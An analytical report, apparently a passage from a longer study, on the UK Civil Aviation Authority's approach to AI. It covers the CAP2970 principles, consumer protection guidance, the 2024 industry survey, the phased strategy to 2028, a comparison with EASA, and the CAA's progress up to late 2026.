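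An exam result is easier to put right, because the CAA can change it. CAP2970 suggests letting candidates challenge questions and giving priority to disputes that affect results. The choice of remedy can also determine whether a candidate passes. Suppose the pass mark is 75% and a candidate gets 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, after losing a mark on a faulty question. If the CAA awards the mark, the candidate has 30 out of 40, or 75%, and passes. If it deletes the question, the candidate has 29 out of 39, or 74.4%, and still fails. Other candidates may have lost the same mark without complaining, so a fair process would correct their results as well.

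### The Consumer and AI Principles

None of the four cases in CAP2970 concerns an airline's decision about a passenger, such as a chatbot wrongly rejecting a claim for a cancelled flight. The CAA addressed passenger protection in April 2025 in CAP3064G, *Protecting Consumers in a Future World of AI-Enabled Aviation*. The paper matches each AI principle with a consumer protection principle and gives companies 25 questions to consider, five for each pair.

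| AI principle | Consumer principle | One of the CAA's questions, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Safety and quality | How do you protect consumers' wellbeing? |
| Transparency and explainability | Information and education | Can all consumers access the information? |
| Fairness and equity | Access and choice | How do you keep prices fair? |
| Accountability and governance | Economic interests | How do you assure value for money? |
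| Contestability and redress | Consumer rights | How do you ensure timely responses? |

The consumer principles are much older than the AI ones. In its general guidance on them, the CAA traces them to a 1962 speech by President Kennedy to the US Congress. The CAA's full list also includes privacy, sustainability and representation, which do not appear separately in the new pairs, although one question under accountability is about data protection.

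For passengers, the new guide's main addition is a broader statement of contestability. CAP2970 says that people "should" have routes to dispute harmful outcomes, while the new guide says that they "must" be able to challenge AI decisions that affect them, through accessible dispute processes and clear routes for appeal. The CAA also tells companies to map how AI affects their consumers, build in protections from the start, provide appropriate human oversight and track the results.

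The stronger wording does not create a new right. The CAA describes its questions as "starting points", not exhaustive requirements. It does not define a fair price, set a deadline for replies or a level of compensation, or require a human to review appeals. The CAA therefore overstates the effect of these questions when its *Artificial Intelligence* web page credits the guidance with "ensuring" that decisions affecting passengers remain open to challenge.

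Some other legal duty would have to bind an airline that ignores the answers. The limits of passenger redress were familiar before the CAA wrote about AI. In 2023 the government promised to make airlines join a dispute resolution scheme and to let the CAA fine companies that break consumer law, but both changes needed legislation, as Travel Weekly's *Government confirms CAA to gain new powers to fine airlines* reported.

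## How the CAA planned to turn the principles into regulation, and what followed

The CAA interpreted the five principles for aviation in CAP2970 but left it to its own teams to turn them into policy. While preparing its strategy, it asked for the industry's views through an online survey in February 2024 and a workshop in March.

### The survey and the workshop

Anyone could answer the survey. The CAA announced it through its alert service, and private pilots could read about it in AOPA UK's *CAA launches AI survey*. On the form, the CAA recommended that respondents first read its papers on terminology and the principles.

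The CAA received 327 responses from 33 countries, according to its *Strategy for AI Survey 2024* (2024). Business and corporate respondents made up 39%, the "industry/service" group 18%, start-ups 8%, academics 5% and government 4%. The published shares add up to 90%, and the CAA didn't explain the rest. Passengers had no category of their own, although fairness and contestability matter to them at least as much as to companies.

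The CAA reported, without giving percentages, that respondents saw the principles as supporting innovation but were unsure about their real-world impact. It concluded that it needed to communicate and collaborate better. That may not be enough, because a developer who reads that a system should be "robust" may understand the word but still not know what evidence to submit.

The summary also lists research projects by level of automation. Supervised automation was the most common, at 36%, and 7% of projects, probably two, aimed at full automation. Every share in the list is a multiple of 1/28, so the figures probably cover only 28 projects, too few to say much about the sector.

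People also chose whether to respond, which can distort the results a lot. Suppose 20% of people in aviation are keen on AI and one in ten of them replies, while only one in a hundred of the others does. Keen people would then send 71% of the replies. The survey was a reasonable way to collect concerns, such as the wish that AI help operators, not hinder them, but it can't show how common those concerns are.

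Even less is known about the workshop. In the main strategy document, the CAA said the survey summary covered both the survey and the workshop, but the summary does not separately report who attended the workshop or what they said.

### Existing rules and whole systems

In Part A of the strategy, the CAA (2024) committed to using existing regulation wherever possible. It would avoid slow changes to legislation by adjusting policy, guidance and "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods a regulator accepts for showing that a company meets a rule. For example, a rule might require equipment to do its job in all foreseeable conditions. That rule would already cover a neural network, so the CAA could keep the rule unchanged and publish a method for showing that the training data covered those conditions.

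This works when a rule is general enough, but not when it gives a duty to a remote pilot who can't intervene. The Law Commission later examined this problem.

The CAA also said it was unlikely to certify particular algorithms or models. It would assess the software system that contains the AI, together with the system's intended function, as it does for other software. This makes sense because the acceptable error rate for a model depends on its use. An image-recognition model that misses one object in a thousand may be excellent for counting suitcases but unacceptable for detecting approaching aircraft.

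However, this approach can duplicate work. If 20 companies build products on the same model, each has to make its own safety case, and the CAA may examine the same weakness 20 times. Separate assessments could also miss the risk that one flaw causes all 20 products to fail at about the same time. The CAA would need a way to track shared components, which Part A doesn't provide.

### Was the CAA ready?

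The CAA then assessed its own readiness, using the eight critical elements that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, expects of a state's oversight system. Its answers on three of them show how far it had got:

- **Legislation.** The CAA thought AI itself might not need new primary legislation, but that the high autonomy it makes possible very likely would.
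- **Qualified staff.** It would "undoubtedly" need AI expertise, and promised a workforce plan for training, recruiting and keeping people.
- **Certification and approval.** It had not fully assessed the effect of AI. It planned to map existing regulations and standards, and to use the five principles to keep its approvals consistent.

ICAO's list is useful because it covers the whole chain of oversight. A well-written rule on neural networks achieves little if no inspector can understand the test results, or if nobody follows up the faults inspectors find. But the list concerns safety and security, so it is much less useful for checking whether the CAA could deal with unfair prices or poor complaints procedures.

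The CAA called this an initial assessment and did not score itself. It listed things to do and promised a more thorough review later.

### The plan to 2028

The CAA organised this work under three "pillars". Under horizon scanning and market insights, it would find out what companies were developing. Under strategic directions, it would turn the findings into questions to investigate, such as how AI could help aviation meet its environmental targets. Under capability, it would build the skills to review regulations across its whole remit.

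A new AI Strategy and Portfolio Hub would coordinate this work, manage the CAA's AI projects, provide expertise to other departments, and report to the government on how the CAA was implementing the principles. The executives in charge of each area would remain responsible for regulatory decisions. A central team could be valuable even without power over those decisions, because the airworthiness and consumer teams might otherwise interpret "explainable" quite differently.

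The CAA borrowed the names of its phases from a flight, but Part A has two versions of the timetable.

| Phase | Executive summary | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-flight checks | 2024–25: deliver the strategy and develop business plans | 2025–26: identify skills and training needs, map standards |
| Taxi | 2025–26: set up the Hub and start joint projects | 2026–28, combined with take-off |
| Take-off | 2026–28: review regulations and prepare mandates for new rules | 2026–28: the same, with more research and projects with industry |

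In its main strategy document, the CAA said it would scope and establish the first parts of the Hub during 2025/26, the financial year ending in March 2026. It only "hoped" to reach the later phases, depending on funding and the pace of developments.

### Rules for its own staff

In Part B, the CAA (2024) described a "human-first" approach to its own use of AI, in which tools should make staff more effective rather than replace them. Staff must not put confidential information into tools the CAA hasn't approved for that purpose, and must not rely solely on AI output.

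New or unusual uses of AI would go through a risk assessment with nine criteria: the government's five principles and four that the CAA added, which are privacy, environmental impact, legal compliance and human oversight. Routine use of ordinary consumer tools would be exempt. The CAA also planned to make suppliers explain how any AI product they offer meets the principles. This gives the principles some practical force, because a supplier with a poor answer could lose the contract.

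The CAA's budget limits how much it can experiment with AI. In an interview for Computing's *The sky's the limit*, the CAA said that giving all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant would cost about £500,000 a year, and that it couldn't spend £200,000 just to see what would work.

### Do the principles bind anyone?

An airline doesn't break the law merely by ignoring all five principles. Even the statutory duty that ministers considered in 2023 would have applied to regulators, not to the companies they oversee. An obvious objection is therefore that the principles bind nobody, and that a company under commercial pressure will follow them only when doing so is cheap.

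Aviation law already binds these companies, and the principles can guide how the CAA applies it. Much of what they do needs the CAA's permission. The CAA's *The UK Civil Aviation Authority 2025 to 2026 Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) describes one example, Amazon's drone deliveries near Darlington, which began in early 2026 after the CAA gave safety and airspace approvals. The drones carry a detect and avoid system, but the operation doesn't depend on it alone. A temporary airspace restriction keeps other traffic away unless air traffic control coordinates it, and one person initially monitors each drone. Amazon must also supply data that the CAA will use in later approvals.

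The CAA's account of the trial mentions neither AI nor the five principles. Existing law was enough to secure human oversight, a limited area of operation and evidence from real flights, which cover much of the principles on safety and accountability. The principles could still help an inspector decide what to ask, such as whether the system has worked in fog as well as sunshine.

If the CAA refuses an application because a system is "insufficiently explainable", the applicant can reasonably ask which legal requirement it has failed. The CAA would then have to show that the lack of explanation leaves a safety requirement unproven, and it has not yet published guidance on how to judge that.

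The other weakness is that an airline does not need safety approval for a customer service chatbot. The CAA does enforce consumer law, so it could act if the chatbot misled passengers about their rights. But if the chatbot gave correct answers and made complaining slow and tiresome, the CAA would find it harder to establish a breach. The reply is therefore convincing for AI that helps to fly aircraft or direct air traffic, but much weaker for fairness and contestability in ordinary commercial dealings.

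### How Europe differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the CAA in telling developers what to do. In 2024 the CAA already described EASA's plan for AI as mature. By 2026 EASA was working on detailed guidance for AI assurance, which it still described as proposed in its conference paper that year. Even as a proposal, the guidance is detailed enough for engineers to design towards, whereas CAP2970 mostly sets out aims.

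The EU's 2024 AI Act amends the bloc's main aviation safety regulation. The UK has no equivalent statute, so the CAA has more freedom to change its approach if the technology develops unexpectedly.

That freedom may have limited practical value. In Part A, the CAA noted that EU requirements could affect products outside the EU through international technical standards. A British manufacturer that wants to sell across Europe will probably design for EASA's requirements anyway, and would have little use for a second, looser set. The CAA may do best to accept the same evidence as EASA where it is good enough, and to write its own guidance only where British conditions or law differ.

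The CAA has kept in contact with EASA and sent representatives to its AI conference in summer 2025. But in his February 2026 letter to ministers, the CAA's chair named other partners for shared approaches to AI: ICAO and the authorities of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### What the CAA had done by spring 2026

There is no clear public evidence that the CAA set up the Hub. The chair didn't mention it in his letter, which he wrote less than two months before the end of the year in which the Hub was due. In November 2026, the CAA's AI web page listed governance frameworks, staff training and pilot projects, but no Hub. The CAA may have created the team under another name or spread its work among existing departments. Either would fit the strategy, in which the CAA said it would keep the Hub's existence under review.

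The CAA's strategic objectives suggest that AI was not a high priority in the plan's first full year. The objectives for 2025/26, listed in its annual report, include Heathrow, drones and hydrogen-powered flight but not AI. For 2026/27 the CAA added an objective to enable aviation to adopt AI tools, and another that includes further use of AI in its own work.

The CAA made more visible progress with small trials. According to its website, it obtained money from DSIT's AI Capability Fund in spring 2025 to test whether AI could extract information from accident investigation reports and help staff review evidence for new drone operations. By spring 2026 it was also testing whether AI could help staff sort mandatory occurrence reports and label each one with subject codes. Staff handle roughly 240 of these reports every working day, based on the chair's figure for 2024.

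The chair also told ministers that the CAA was using AI to improve its banks of exam questions. The CAA had therefore started work on both of the internal examples in CAP2970 within two years, which is a decent result for a regulator with little money for experiments. Its website gave no accuracy figures for the occurrence-report trial, so it is too early to say whether the software helps.

The annual reports add little detail. The chair said the 2024/25 report contained a first update on the strategy. In the 2025/26 report, published in July 2026, he wrote, probably accurately, that the CAA had made progress with AI in "some limited areas" of its business. In the same report, the CAA's Consumer Panel, which advises it on passengers' interests, said it had helped staff map where companies use or could use AI throughout a passenger's journey.

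### The ministers' second request

On 28 January 2026, ministers wrote to regulators about AI again, and this time they included transport regulators, among them the CAA and the Office of Rail and Road. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and Department for Business and Trade, 2026) lists 19 recipients. Ministers asked each regulator to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year.

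The emphasis had changed since 2024, and the new request was mainly about helping companies adopt AI safely. The government's summary of it doesn't mention the five principles. Annual reporting improves on the single update of 2024 because readers can compare one year's promises with the next year's results.

The CAA's chair, Sir Stephen Hillier, replied on 9 February, 12 days later. He wrote that the CAA had reviewed its strategy internally in December 2025, and that its board had agreed in January to make AI adoption in aerospace a priority for the year. He made several commitments with dates:

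- Work with ministers' departments to clarify and publish the CAA's AI strategy, ambitions and timelines by May 2026.
- Update its progress report in summer 2026.
- Finish a new study of AI in the sector, and discussions with other regulators, in September 2026.
- Publish initial regulatory guidance early in 2027, for each of the CAA's functions "as appropriate".

The nearest thing to a May plan is a section of the CAA's AI web page headed "Our focus for 2026/27", which was online by 6 June. It announced two programmes, one to map how the sector uses AI, the pace of adoption and where new risks arise, and another to look for gaps and overlaps between the CAA's rules, those of other UK regulators and those of other countries. These are sensible subjects, but the section is less detailed than the chair's letter and gives no milestones within the year and no measure of success.

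The CAA had already begun collecting evidence for the mapping work. Its *Call for Insights* (2025), a survey open from 11 April to 6 June 2025, asked companies and researchers which AI systems they were developing, how close these were to use, and what regulatory problems they expected. These questions were more useful than the general ones of 2024 because a regulator can plan around a list of products and dates.

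In summer 2026 the CAA carried out a rapid study of more than 200 uses of AI and published the findings as an infographic. It reported that organisations already use AI in aircraft design and maintenance, airport operations, air traffic management and customer services. The study is a far better starting point than 28 research projects, but the total does not measure how widely AI is used. A tool on trial at one airport and a tool that every airline relies on could each count as one use. To decide where to send inspectors, the CAA would also need to know how many organisations use each tool and what happens when it fails.

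In late November, two months after the date in the chair's letter, the CAA still described the work on overlapping regulations as under way on its website. It may not have updated the text. The results matter for the guidance due in early 2027 because a company that uses AI to set fares, for example, needs to know whether to take its questions to the CAA, the competition authority or the data protection regulator. If the guidance comes out on time, it will appear about three years after CAP2970.
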